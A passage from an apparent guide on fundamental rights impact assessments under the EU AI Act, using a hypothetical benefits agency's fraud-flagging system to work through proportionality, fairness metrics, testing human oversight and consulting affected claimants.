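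Averages can also hide the most serious cases. An average delay of 21 days may include ten households that waited more than 60 days. If their landlords can end a tenancy after two missed payments, those households could lose their homes, and a back payment in the third month would not restore a tenancy that had already ended. The log can identify these households but cannot show whether they kept their homes.

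### The test in Article 52(1)

An agency cannot tell from a severity rating whether it may go ahead. In *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights*, Ferrigno, Rotolo and colleagues (2025) point out that AI increasingly affects aspects of life that are hard to quantify, such as dignity and autonomy. They propose assessing risks to them qualitatively through proportionality analysis, the method lawyers use when rights and interests conflict.

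In EU law, the test comes from Article 52(1) of the Charter of Fundamental Rights. The Charter binds national authorities only when they implement EU law, so the agency's lawyers must first check how far it covers a national housing benefit. A few rights, such as the prohibition of torture, allow no limitation at all. For the others, a limitation must meet six conditions, the last three of which courts treat as parts of proportionality:

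1. A law provides for it.
2. It respects the essence of the right.
3. It genuinely serves an objective of general interest recognised by the EU, or protects the rights of others.
4. It is suitable, meaning it can achieve that objective.
5. It is necessary, meaning no milder measure would achieve the objective equally well.
6. Its benefits are in proportion to the harm it does.

The right most obviously at stake is the right to social and housing assistance, which Article 34 of the Charter recognises. The agency has to identify the law that lets it withhold this assistance during a check. If that law requires an officer's decision first, stopping the 720 payments before a review fails condition 1, however much money it saved. The telemetry would then be decisive evidence that the agency exceeded its legal power.

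A three-week delay followed by back payment probably leaves the essence of the right intact, if the claimant can appeal. Withholding the money with no end date, no reasons and nobody to complain to would come much closer to abolishing the right. Protecting public money is a legitimate objective.

The agency can use its measurements to assess suitability. In the earlier example, 30 percent of flagged claims were irregular, compared with about 5 percent of all claims, so flagging finds irregular claims far better than random selection would. This supports checking the flagged claims, but the agency needs a separate justification for stopping payment during the check.

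The necessity condition requires comparing alternatives. The *DPIA-FRIA Model Template* has a yes-or-no box for whether less intrusive methods could obtain the same results, but a reviewer can learn very little from a tick. The agency should list the alternatives and estimate what each would cost.

Suppose the agency checks 1,000 flagged claims, of which 300 are irregular and 700 correct. Each household receives €600 a month, and the irregular claims are overpaid by an average of €200 a month. A check takes three weeks, or 0.7 months. If the agency keeps paying during the check, it overpays 300 × €200 × 0.7 = €42,000. If it later recovers 80 percent of that, it loses €8,400.

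| Measure during the check | Public money lost | Effect on the 700 households with correct claims |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the whole payment | None | Each goes without €420 until the check ends |
| Hold back only the disputed amount, on average €200 a month | None | Each goes without €140 until the check ends |
| Keep paying and reclaim overpayments later | €8,400 | None |

Withholding only the disputed amount protects as much money as stopping the whole payment and does less harm, so stopping the whole payment is not necessary when partial withholding is possible. An officer can withhold part of a payment only if they can tell which amount is in dispute, and a score of 0.81 doesn't indicate that.

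When the officer cannot tell, the milder measure is to keep paying, which loses €8,400. The agency could therefore argue that the milder measure does not work equally well and that stopping payments is necessary after all. Almost any harsh measure passes condition 5 if "equally well" is read strictly enough. The remaining question, under condition 6, is whether saving €8,400, or €12 per household, justifies leaving 700 households without €420 each. Most people would probably say no, but that judgement does not follow from the arithmetic alone.

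The case would be harder if all 300 irregular claimants were entitled to nothing and the agency never recovered any money. Continued payment would then lose €126,000, or €180 per correct household. Reclaiming money also harms people, since a claimant who made an honest mistake ends up in debt. In every version, the relevant benefit is how much more the stop achieves than the next mildest measure. An agency that credits the stop with all the savings from finding 300 irregular claims is including money that the milder measure would also have saved.

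### Who decides

*Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a study by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, explains that providers and deployers can assess the risk to a right, but only a court can decide whether they have violated it. In the study's outline of an assessment, the last step is to judge whether the interference is necessary and whether the risks are acceptable given the benefits, taking into account ways to reach the same goal without AI.

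Mantelero said in an interview with APDCAT that the data protection officer is the most suitable person within the agency to carry out the assessment, because this officer already knows how to do a DPIA. The manager responsible for the benefit, however, should sign the decision on the outcome. Data protection law requires the officer to be free of conflicts of interest, and someone who approves stopping payments can hardly give independent advice on it. The file should show whether the officer agreed with the decision.

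### SyRI, a system that failed without an error rate

The Hague District Court (2020) applied a closely related test to SyRI, a Dutch government system for detecting benefit and tax fraud. SyRI could link 17 categories of data from different authorities, including work, tax and housing data, and compare them with a risk model. The model gave points for each risk indicator, and a total above a cut-off could lead to a "risk report" marking a person as worth investigating. The minister could keep the report for up to two years, and no law required anyone to inform the person.

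The court judged the legislation under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life, and accepted much of the state's case. It found the legislation's aim legitimate. The state put welfare fraud at between half a billion and a billion euros, and nobody disputed the figure. The claimants argued that SyRI projects had produced no results, but the court held that the state did not have to prove in advance that the instrument was effective. The court also did not consider risk profiles unlawful in themselves.

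The legislation failed because it did not strike a fair balance between fighting fraud and protecting private life. The state had kept the risk model and its indicators secret, arguing that people could otherwise adapt their behaviour. The court therefore could not check how the model worked or whether anyone had validated it. The authorities had used SyRI only in so-called problem districts, and the court saw a risk that the system would make links based on bias, for example against poorer people or immigrants. Without seeing the model, nobody could assess whether the safeguards removed that risk. Each participating body also judged only whether its own data were necessary, and no independent party reviewed the whole project in advance.

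The court never established how often SyRI was wrong. A low error rate would have helped the state's case, but people still would not have known how to contest a risk report, and the review would still have been missing. The judgment does not ban every confidential model, because the court left open the possibility that other legal safeguards might make up for a lack of insight. If one team at the benefits agency approves the use of the income register and another approves the household data, somebody still has to judge the combined effect on the claimant.

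### Why fairness measures conflict

The agency must also make a judgement when it reports whether the system treats two groups equally, because "equally" can refer to several different rates. Let *p* be a group's base rate, the share of its claims that are irregular. Let *v* be the precision and *m* the miss rate, the share of irregular claims that the system fails to flag. As shares of all claims in the group:

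```
irregular claims flagged  = (1 − m) × p
all claims flagged        = (1 − m) × p ÷ v
correct claims flagged    = (1 − m) × p × (1 − v) ÷ v
```

Correct claims make up 1 − *p* of the group, so dividing the last line by 1 − *p* gives the false positive rate:

```
false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − m)
```

Now suppose that precision is 0.6 and the miss rate 0.4 in both groups, but that the base rate is 10 percent in one and 30 percent in the other. The formula gives 0.1/0.9 × 0.4/0.6 × 0.6, or 4.4 percent, for one group and 0.3/0.7 × 0.4/0.6 × 0.6, or 17.1 percent, for the other. With 1,000 claims in each group, the numbers are:

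| | Base rate 10% | Base rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular claims | 100 | 300 |
| Irregular claims flagged | 60 | 180 |
| Correct claims | 900 | 700 |
| Correct claims flagged | 40 | 120 |
| False positive rate | 4.4% | 17.1% |

The agency could truthfully report that a flag is equally reliable in both groups and that the system misses the same share of irregular claims in both, but a critic could correctly point out that people with correct claims are almost four times as likely to be flagged if they belong to the group where irregular claims are more common.

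Adjusting the threshold cannot remove the conflict. To lower the second group's false positive rate to 4.4 percent, the system could flag only 31 of that group's 700 correct claims. If precision stays at 0.6, the system will catch about 47 of the 300 irregular claims and miss 84 percent. If the miss rate stays at 0.4, precision has to rise to 85 percent, which would take a better model for that group, and it would then differ between the groups. The conflict disappears only if the base rates are equal, or if the system makes no false flags or catches nothing.

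Which measure matters most depends on what a flag does. If a flag stops the rent money, false positives harm people with correct claims, which is a strong reason to compare false positive rates. If it only sends the claim to an officer, equal precision may matter more, because officers who learn that flags are less reliable for one group may treat that group differently. Large missed overpayments can grow into debts, so the miss rate affects claimants too. The agency should choose its main measure before it sees the results, and publish the others alongside it. One employer told FRA that it chose a bias measure it could easily explain to non-technical colleagues, but that ten other measures could give "10 different stories".

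The selective labels problem makes base rates uncertain, so the agency should not defend a false positive rate of 17 percent with a base rate from its own selective checks.

### What organisations assess now

FRA's study, published in December 2025, shows how far practice is from these methods. The researchers interviewed 38 people about AI in asylum, education, employment, law enforcement and public benefits, in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. Of these, 11 were providers, 10 were deployers, 5 were from organisations that were both, and 12 were experts. The researchers also heard from 18 members of the public in interviews and focus groups.

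None of the providers or deployers interviewed assessed fundamental rights in a structured way. Most looked at data protection, technical performance, and legal or business risk. In public benefits, five of the eight respondents from providers and deployers mentioned bias without prompting, and five mentioned privacy or data protection. None mentioned the right to social security and social assistance, which a benefits system exists to serve, although one referred to a possible loss of income. The interviews took place between summer 2024 and early 2025, before the AI Act's duties applied, and the sample is too small to represent the field.

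The cause may be partly commercial. One provider in public benefits said that customers had not shown enough interest in fundamental rights to make internal guidelines worth developing. An asylum authority said one of the "unspoken premises" was that its system did not compromise the rights to asylum, a fair trial and non-discrimination, so there was no written claim to test.

### Whether impacts are found or constructed

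Measuring more may not fix these omissions. In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability*, Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2021) distinguish harms, which people experience, from "impacts", which assessors construct. Somebody decides which harms count, how to express them and who must answer for them. Drawing on the history of impact assessment in other fields, they warn that organisations may define the impacts of algorithms as metrics that suit their own procedures but are far removed from the harm. For example, "average days to restored payment" is easy to show on a dashboard, but it would be the same even if every affected family had borrowed from a loan shark.

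In FRA's interviews, a deployer of a system that assesses risks posed by prisoners reported that two audits had found no bias related to the variables the system used. An expert said the same system appeared to systematically assign higher risk to Roma prisoners. Both statements may be true, because if ethnic origin was not among the variables, an audit of those variables could find nothing about it.

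The case for measurement is also strong, because judgement without numbers can be arbitrary or self-serving. A manager who writes "the impact on claimants is limited" has a stake in the answer and risks nothing, because the claim is too vague to disprove. If the manager instead writes "no payment will stop for more than 21 days", payment records could show that the claim is false.

Metcalf and colleagues show that a metric is not the harm itself. Measurement is still useful, since an eviction happens whether or not anyone counts it, and counting evictions is better than guessing. The agency can answer much of their objection by stating, next to each metric, which harm it stands for, and by listing the harms that have no metric.

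The agency can also test its ratings by having two assessors independently rate the same twenty stopped payments for gravity. If one rates most of them "low" and the other "very high", the ratings reflect the assessor more than the cases, and the agency needs clearer definitions of the levels. Agreement would be less conclusive because both assessors could make the same mistake, particularly if they work in the same office and neither has ever missed a rent payment.

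### Recording a judgement so that others can test it

"The measure is proportionate" is a conclusion without reasons. A usable record lets a reader who disagrees find the exact point of disagreement, which may be a number, a missing alternative or the weight given to a harm. For the stopped payments, it might look like this:

| Part of the record | Example |
|---|---|
| Question | May the agency stop a payment while it checks a flagged claim? |
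| Findings | 700 of 1,000 flags were wrong; a check takes three weeks; the agency recovers 80 percent of overpayments |
| Severity | Gravity: very high for tenants without savings. Effort: high, because back payment does not restore a lost tenancy |
| Alternatives | Hold back the disputed amount; keep paying and reclaim later |
| Decision | Keep paying, unless an officer can identify the disputed amount and holds back only that |
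| Reason | A saving of €12 per correct household does not justify withholding €420 |
| Not known | How many households fell into arrears; how many irregular claimants reclaiming would push into debt |
| Decided by | The head of housing benefit; the data protection officer agreed; the finance director objected that recovery rates may fall |
| Reconsider if | Recovery falls below 50 percent, or checks take longer than four weeks on average |

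The last row makes the decision what Ferrigno and colleagues would call defeasible, meaning it stands until new information overturns it. The agency should set these conditions when it makes the decision, because a manager who sets them later can choose ones that the current figures happen to meet. Telemetry from the payment system can track the recovery rate and the length of checks every month, and an alert can tell the head of housing benefit when either crosses its limit. At a recovery rate of 50 percent, continued payment would lose €21,000, or €30 per correct household. The head may well decide that €30 is still too little to justify stopping the rent money, but has to make that decision again and sign it.

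## Finding out whether human oversight works

The benefits agency has decided to keep paying during a check unless an officer can identify the disputed amount. This protects claimants only if officers notice and act when a flag is wrong. Element (e) of the FRIA only requires the agency to describe its human oversight. To find out whether the oversight works, the agency has to learn how many of the system's mistakes its officers catch, which it can't work out from a log of their reviews.

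### What Articles 14 and 26(2) require

Article 14 mostly addresses the provider, which must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The provider may build oversight measures into the software or specify ones for the agency to carry out. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the system must enable officers to understand its capacities and limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, override or disregard that output, and stop the system. Under Article 26(2), the agency must choose competent, trained officers and give them authority and support, but it may otherwise organise its staff as it likes.

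Neither article sets a minimum review time or a share of errors that officers must catch. Article 14(5) requires a specific procedure only for remote biometric identification, where two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This rule has exceptions for policing and border control.

| Requirement | What a log can show | What the agency has to find out elsewhere |
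|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Whether an officer opened the screen explaining the score | Whether the officer understood it |
| Awareness of automation bias | How often the officer agrees with the system | Whether the flags were right |
| Power to override | Which flags officers rejected, and whether a supervisor reinstated them | Whether officers wanted to reject more but did not dare |
| Power to stop the system | Who stopped it and when | Whether officers who never stopped it knew that they could |
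| Competence and training | Who completed the course | Whether they can recognise a wrong flag |
| Support | Cases per officer and time per case | Whether targets made officers hurry |

### Why logs disprove better than they prove

Suppose the agency's rules require officers to read the claim, the payslips and the register extract, twelve pages in all. Officer R17 closed the review of claim 48213 after 39 seconds, which is strong evidence that R17 did not read them. A review of 20 minutes would not prove that R17 had read them, because R17 may have spent 18 of those minutes on the telephone.

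Staff rosters can extend this kind of disproof to a whole month. If each of the 600 flags in March needs fifteen minutes, the officers need 150 hours. If the officers were rostered for only 60 hours of reviews, at most 240 reviews can have taken that long. If the log still shows fifteen minutes for every flag, officers must have had several cases open at once.

A low override rate can also disprove a claim of good oversight if the agency knows how many flags were wrong. Suppose an independent check finds that officers should have rejected 20 percent of flags, based on the papers already in the file, but they rejected only 5 percent. Even if every rejection was right, they missed at least three quarters of the wrong flags. If supervisors reinstated 12 of the 30 flags that officers rejected in March, the agency should not write that officers have the final say.

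### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

A dispute in the United States shows what review times can and cannot prove. The health insurer Cigna uses a process called PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis") to compare each claim with a list of the tests and treatments the company accepts for each diagnosis. Claims that don't match go to a company doctor, who can sign the denial.

In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported from internal records that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022. The doctors had spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor alone had denied 121,000. A former Cigna doctor described signing 50 denials in ten seconds. Every month, the company sent its doctors a scorecard of the PxDx cases they had cleared.

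Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said that it had created the process to speed up payment for routine screenings. Patients sued after the article, and in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), the company says that the 1.2-second figure is inaccurate and would not support their case anyway. According to Cigna, its doctors approve a denial after reviewing the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) also denies that PxDx is an "algorithm".

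In March 2025, the judge dismissed part of the case, including all claims by three of the six plaintiffs, and let the rest continue. Courthouse News notes that such a ruling does not decide the merits. In August 2026, the parties were still questioning witnesses, and their *Joint Stipulation* (2026) proposed a timetable in which arguments over whether the case can proceed as a class action would run until March 2027.

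If the average is correct, the doctors could not have read patients' files. That does not settle the dispute, because Cigna says its review consists of comparing codes with a policy. The average also doesn't show how the doctors spent their time. A doctor who studies one coverage policy for an hour and then signs 3,000 denials under it averages 1.2 seconds per claim. That doctor may understand the policy well but know nothing about the patients.

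Cigna refused to pay for a blood test that had confirmed vitamin D deficiency in one patient, Nick van Terheyden, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal. Seven months after the test, an outside doctor reviewed his medical record and found the test justified. Before measuring how long officers take, the benefits agency should therefore specify what they have to look at.

Time targets can also limit reviews in which doctors do open the file. A later ProPublica report, republished by the US doctors' group PNHP, describes Cigna dashboards from early 2022 that listed four minutes for deciding whether to approve a treatment in advance. Doctors complained to a colleague that they could not do a good job in that time. A log of four-minute reviews would show that the doctors met the target but not that they had complained about it.

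### Two teams with the same override rate

Suppose two teams of officers each review the same 1,000 flags, and the papers in the file show that 50 of them are wrong. The careful team overrides exactly those 50, while the other team overrides 50 at random. Both logs show an override rate of 5 percent.

| | Careful team | Random team |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides in the log | 50 | 50 |
| Wrong flags overridden | 50 | 2.5 on average |
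| Correct flags overridden | 0 | 47.5 on average |
| Wrong results after review | 0 | 95 on average |
| Known errors caught in a test | 36 of 40 | 2 of 40 |

Without review, there would have been 50 wrong results. The random team nearly doubles that number, yet its log looks identical to the careful team's.

The last row comes from a test in which the agency gives each team 40 flags it knows to be wrong. The careful team catches 90 percent of them and the random team catches 5 percent. With only 40 errors, these rates are imprecise, but their 95 percent intervals are far apart, at roughly 76 to 97 percent and 1 to 17 percent. The same test could not reliably distinguish a team that catches 34 errors from one that catches 30.

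The agency could also tell the teams apart by rechecking only the 50 flags that each one overrode. That would take less work, but it would not show how many wrong flags each team had accepted among the other 950.

### Running the test without harming applicants

The agency must never change a real claimant's score for the sake of a test. It can use invented claims instead:

1. Write fictional claims, or alter closed ones until nobody could recognise the claimant.
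2. Plant errors of the kinds that occur in practice, such as another person's wages or last year's income, and leave the correct information in the file.
3. Ask two experienced officers who won't take the test to decide separately whether each flag is right. Drop any claim on which they disagree.
4. Mix the 40 wrong flags with, say, 160 correct ones. Otherwise an officer who rejects everything would get a perfect score.
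5. Load the claims into a copy of the system that cannot send letters or change payments. To test officers during normal work, put the claims in the live queue with the same block and a marker that officers can't see.
6. Tell officers that tests take place, but not when or with which claims.
7. Count the wrong flags that officers caught and the correct flags that they rejected.

At fifteen minutes each, 200 test claims take 50 hours of officers' time away from real applicants. One flag in five is wrong in this test, compared with one in twenty in the example above. Officers who keep finding errors may look harder than usual, so the test probably somewhat overstates how well they catch errors in normal work. To match the one-in-twenty share, the agency would need 800 claims and 200 hours, which it could spread over a year in the live queue.

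Comparing an announced test with a hidden one can show why officers miss errors. If officers catch 36 of 40 wrong flags when they know they are being tested, but only 18 of 40 when the flags are hidden in the live queue, they know how to recognise a wrong flag but something about their normal work prevents them from doing so. Giving them more time per case would then help more than further training.

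The method works only where somebody knows the right answer. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which sets out a framework for human oversight, gives the example of software that transcribes recorded job interviews and scores each applicant's fit. The main risk is that the software scores applicants below their actual suitability, and nobody can observe how suitable rejected applicants would have been. A tester could still plant a faulty transcript and see whether recruiters notice that it doesn't match the recording.

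Because the claimants are fictional, the agency can run the test before launch. The result is one of the few measurements of oversight available for the first FRIA. Under element (e), the agency could write: "In January 2028, officers rejected 36 of 40 wrong flags and 5 of 160 correct ones in an announced test." This is more informative than "trained officers review every flag", and a later test can contradict it.

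### What experiments have found

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre that tested whether human overseers correct a discriminatory system. The participants were 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany.

The researchers first asked 528 members of the public to add up numbers for five minutes and to play a game about repaying borrowed money. They used the results to train "generic" models, which took gender and nationality into account, and "fair" models, which did not. Each professional then made twelve mock hiring or lending decisions, each time choosing between two of these people. About a third of the professionals had advice from a generic model, about a third had advice from a fair one, and the rest had no advice. The researchers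 warned those with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair models than the discriminatory ones, and followed neither very closely. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a conference paper by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports that even when the model graded one applicant two points higher than the other, professionals chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time. A log of those pairs would show an override rate of about 45 percent, which many assessments would present as vigorous oversight.

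The advice still changed who was chosen. Without AI, the professionals favoured women over men. With the fair models this bias disappeared, and with the generic models it turned into discrimination against women. The fair models did not remove bias by nationality. The professionals' own preferences influenced their choices to the same degree in all three groups. Most of them would have earned significantly more by following the advice, so their overrides made the choices less accurate on average.

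Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, a tendency to reject a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. In follow-up interviews, participants saw their role as representing their employer and did not say they were willing to challenge its guidelines. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override. The stakes were a few euros and the professionals knew only six facts about each applicant, so the percentages won't apply to a benefits office. But the study shows that frequent overriding and discriminatory influence can occur together.

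Other experiments found that people relied on the machine too much. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes one in which participants anchored on a risk score, so it did not make their decisions more accurate and in some conditions widened the racial disparity in them. In another, from 2020, dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports that in a University of Washington laboratory experiment on biased hiring advice, bias fell by 13 percent when participants first took a test meant to detect their subconscious bias.

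Experience does not reliably protect against this. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), a study of gender bias in recruiting, cites earlier research in which experienced recruiters performed worse than inexperienced ones when given higher-quality AI advice. The researchers compared this to falling asleep at the wheel. If the same happened at the agency, a more accurate version 2.4.0 could make its senior officers less watchful.

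How much officers rely on the score can also change over time. A 2018 study of judges in Kentucky, also cited in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, found that they adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations but gradually returned toward their earlier habits. The agency therefore can't assume that its officers trust the score too much or too little, or that a result from the first month still holds after a year. It should repeat the test regularly and after each new version.

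### The draft standard on human oversight

A European standard may eventually make such tests more common. CEN has drafted prEN 18229-3, the part of its AI trustworthiness framework that covers human oversight. The draft came out on 7 August 2026 and was open for public comment until 7 October. The German standards institute still lists it as a draft, so it gives providers no legal protection yet.

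The table of contents of the CEN draft divides oversight measures into retrospective review, intervention triggered by an alert, and continuous monitoring. It lists clauses on overloaded overseers, the time available to react, testing for automation bias, and the functions for disregarding, overriding and reversing an output. The draft also covers when a provider may leave oversight measures to the deployer, and limits on the remaining risk.

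CEN intends the document mainly for providers, the organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. The agency can ask the provider whether it has tested for automation bias, who took part and which errors they had to find. A good result would show that people can catch errors with this interface, but it would be weak evidence that R17 can, because R17 has a longer queue and a manager waiting for the figures.

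### The cost of monitoring reviewers

Every measure in this section records how individual officers work, and data protection law covers those records too. Article 26(7) requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk AI system on those workers. That rule may not cover an officer who reviews scores about other people. But Annex III also lists AI that monitors and evaluates workers, so software that automatically rates the officers' reviews could itself be high-risk. The agency should consult staff representatives about the tests in any case, because officers who suspect a trap will spend their effort on spotting fictional claims.

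Officers may also change how they work to meet the metric. If the agency requires fifteen minutes per flag, some will leave a file open without reading it. If it expects a 5 percent override rate, an officer with 100 flags can reject any five. Either change would improve the logged figures without helping claimants, and could harm them.

Asking for reasons can distort reviews too. Gaudeul and colleagues recommend letting users justify their overrides, which would help the agency learn from those decisions. But if officers must write an explanation only when they reject a flag, upholding it becomes quicker. The agency can reduce this effect by also requiring reasons for a random sample of upheld flags.

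EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and potential biases. This is reasonable as feedback, but each person's sample is usually too small to support rankings. If four officers share the 40 known errors equally, each sees ten, and an officer who catches seven may have a true catch rate anywhere from about 35 to 93 percent. The agency can give officers their own results privately, report only the team's total in the FRIA, and then delete the individual scores. It could then no longer identify a persistently careless officer, but ten errors per officer are too few to do that reliably.

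## Hearing affected people before use and through complaints

The planted-error test shows whether officers catch the mistakes that someone at the agency thought to plant, so it misses harms that nobody there foresaw. Suppose a claimant has moved into a women's refuge. Her claim form gives the new address, but the agency's contact file still has the old one. The system flags her claim, an officer writes to the old address to ask for her tenancy papers, and her former husband opens the letter and learns which town she lives in. The log contains a `letter_sent` entry and no error. A refuge worker who read the draft letter would probably have noticed the problem.

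### What affected people know

Households can also tell the agency how serious a harm is. In the earlier example, a three-week stop left each household €420 short. One family covers that from savings, while another pays the rent and goes without heating. The payment system records €420 in both cases. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026), a voluntary method for assessing how AI systems affect human rights, points out that how much effort people need to overcome a harm depends on their age, their position in society and the circumstances.

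Some harms cannot be expressed as an amount. A widower may find it humiliating to prove for the third time that he lives alone, but the log records only three document requests. A neighbour who hears about it may decide not to claim, and the log does not include people who never claim. Claimants also know whether they could use a remedy that the agency formally offers. If the complaints line closes at four and a claimant works until five, the agency's records will show only that she did not complain.

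Working through a list of rights does not solve this problem. *Delivering on the Promise of the Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments* (Lasek-Markey and Hogan, 2025) argues that AI can affect more than the 23 rights the AI Act identifies.

Claimants' knowledge has limits too. The woman in the refuge doesn't know whether a score or a random check led to her letter, or how many other people received one. Her account establishes that the harm can happen. The agency can then estimate how often it happens by counting letters sent to an address other than the one on the claim, which nobody would have thought to do without hearing from her.

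### What the law says about consultation

Article 27 does not expressly require deployers to consult anyone. Recital 96, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, says that deployers, particularly in the public sector, "could involve" representatives of affected groups, independent experts and civil society organisations in the assessment and in designing measures for when a risk occurs. Recitals guide how courts read a law but create no duties of their own, so an agency that consults nobody can still complete all six elements.

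ECNL accepts that the Act only encourages participation, but advises civil society organisations to demand it, because a deployer cannot accurately assess all the impacts without their input. A lawyer could argue from this that the duty in element (d) to set out specific risks includes a duty to ask people, if the agency can discover a specific risk only by asking them. The argument's weak point is that Article 27 names only one source that the agency must take into account, the provider's information. No court has had to decide the question, because the article does not apply until December 2027.

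Data protection law goes slightly further. Article 35(9) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires an organisation preparing a DPIA to seek the views of the people whose data it will process, or of their representatives, "where appropriate". The benefits agency therefore has to ask them or have a reason for not asking, and it can use the answers in its FRIA. The duty doesn't cover people the agency holds no data about, such as some landlords.

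### The case for and against a wider duty

ENNHRI, a network of nearly 50 national human rights institutions in Europe, considers engagement with affected people essential and wants it to continue throughout the FRIA, with particular attention to people at risk of marginalisation. It cites HUDERIA in support, but HUDERIA lets each organisation decide whether to consult at all.

In *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act*, a report coordinated by the Spanish consumer federation CECU, Russo Botero and Scott (2025) argue that deployers should address the concerns people raise and justify their decisions. They also want refusing or halting deployment to remain possible throughout. They worry that FRIAs will otherwise become an internal box-ticking exercise.

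Opponents can point to cost and delay. Thirty interviews, with interpreters, notes and a small payment for each person, could easily take the agency two months, and Russo Botero and Scott accept that participation needs extra funding. EU lawmakers are also trying to reduce paperwork, though their July 2026 amendment is weak evidence that consultation costs too much. It tells the AI Office to help deployers meet Article 27 "in a simplified manner", but it attributes the "heavier than expected" compliance burden under the Act to late standards and late national arrangements.

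The people who turn up are usually unrepresentative, so the agency cannot rely on them to estimate how common a harm is. Hearing from thirty volunteers would not establish that 20 percent of claimants fall into arrears, for example. But the agency needs only one credible account to learn that a letter may reveal a refuge resident's whereabouts.

The objection that consultation is too burdensome is stronger for minor systems. HUDERIA includes an early sorting step to avoid burdening low-risk systems, and a tool that only sorts incoming post may need no more than a conversation with a tenants' group. Two months is a modest delay for a system that can lead to rent money being withheld. Organisations may also consult little if the choice is left entirely to them. FRA's *Better legislation* (2025) found that human rights impact assessments of new laws in the EU are often superficial, with limited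 stakeholder participation. Lawmaking differs from buying software, but benefits agencies are unlikely to be much more open to criticism than ministries are.

### Whom to ask

HUDERIA's consultation process begins by identifying the people the system may affect. It suggests giving particular weight to those who face disproportionate risk, those especially vulnerable to harm, and those with little influence over how the system works. For the agency, these groups would include self-employed tenants, whose income is often wrong in the register, people in hospital, and people who struggle with official letters.

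The assessors then consider what their own backgrounds may keep them from seeing, a step HUDERIA calls "positionality reflection". This can become a formality in which team members only describe their education, but it is useful if it changes whom they consult. If nobody on the team has ever claimed a benefit or rented from a private landlord, the team should record that and find people who have.

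Inviting claimants at random is likely to miss problems that affect few of them. If a problem affects 1 in 100 claimants, a random group of 12 has about an 11 percent chance (1 − 0.99^12) of including anyone who has it. If it affects 1 in 20, the chance is about 46 percent. The agency has to look for affected people deliberately, usually through organisations that already know them. It should speak to claimants as well as the organisations' staff, because a tenants' association, for example, may know mostly long-standing tenants who speak the local language well.

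People may also hesitate to criticise the agency that pays their rent. An outside organisation can hold the interviews and pass its notes to the agency with the names removed.

### When to ask and what to tell people

The guide by ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights treats consultation as one of five phases, but has it run alongside the other four. These are planning, assessing and reducing the impacts, deciding on deployment and reporting publicly, and monitoring. ECNL lists several points at which people can contribute. Applied to the benefits agency, they might look like this:

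| Time | What answers can still change | Question for claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Before the assessment | Which groups and rights the agency examines | Whose income is the register likely to get wrong? |
| During the assessment | The list of harms and the severity ratings | What happens in your home if €420 arrives three weeks late? |
| While designing safeguards | Letters, deadlines and the complaint route | Could you get these papers within ten days? |
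| After launch | The next update of the FRIA | Did you try to complain and give up? |

The agency should hold the first conversation before it signs the purchase contract, because afterwards it can change its letters but probably not the product. HUDERIA's "zero questions" belong at this stage. They include whether existing technology and processes would solve the problem better, and ENNHRI wants similar questions in the official FRIA template. Claimants may have useful answers. For example, if half of all errors come from one confusing question on the claim form, rewriting it could prevent more errors than the agency would find using a score.

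People can't comment sensibly on a system that the agency describes only as "a digital tool to support officers". They need to know which data it uses, what happens after a flag, how often it is wrong and what the alternatives are. Counts are easier to discuss than rates. A tenant learns more from "the system will wrongly flag about 150 households a month" than from "the false positive rate is 4 percent". The agency may want to keep some criteria secret so that people can't game them, but it can still explain how a flag affects a household.

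Participants need this information a few days before the meeting, in a language and format they can use. HUDERIA's criteria include accessibility and training for participants, and it also mentions limited resources, digital divides and the difficulty of reaching isolated people. It gives less guidance on the questions themselves. When the Council of Europe published the method in April 2026, it had not yet developed the detailed materials on choosing participants and consultation methods.

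### Power over the result

Before consulting affected people, the agency should explain what their answers can change. If it has already signed the contract, printed the letters and announced the launch date, it is only collecting reactions. ECNL treats token input with no influence as one sign of a weak FRIA.

An advisory body such as Amsterdam's Participation Council can object to a system, but the agency makes the decision. The agency could give participants more power, for example by promising not to launch until they have tested the complaint route and found that it works. Either way, someone in the agency must have the authority to say no. ENNHRI cites Rotterdam, where an impact assessment concluded that the city should not use a fraud detection system because it might not meet the required level of transparency and legality.

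Participants' agreement also has limits. Suppose 25 of 30 people accept a three-week delay because they want the agency to catch cheats, and the other five describe how they nearly lost their flats. The majority cannot consent to an eviction on behalf of those five, and a vote cannot make an unlawful measure lawful. The agency should use the discussion as evidence about severity and alternatives, but the responsible manager still has to make and sign the decision.

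### Recording disagreement

"Stakeholders were broadly supportive" hides what a later reader most needs to know. A better record lists each concern, the answer and any disagreement that remains:

| Concern | Agency's answer | Position afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A refuge warns that letters may go to an old address | Officers will use the address on the claim | The refuge agrees and will test it before launch |
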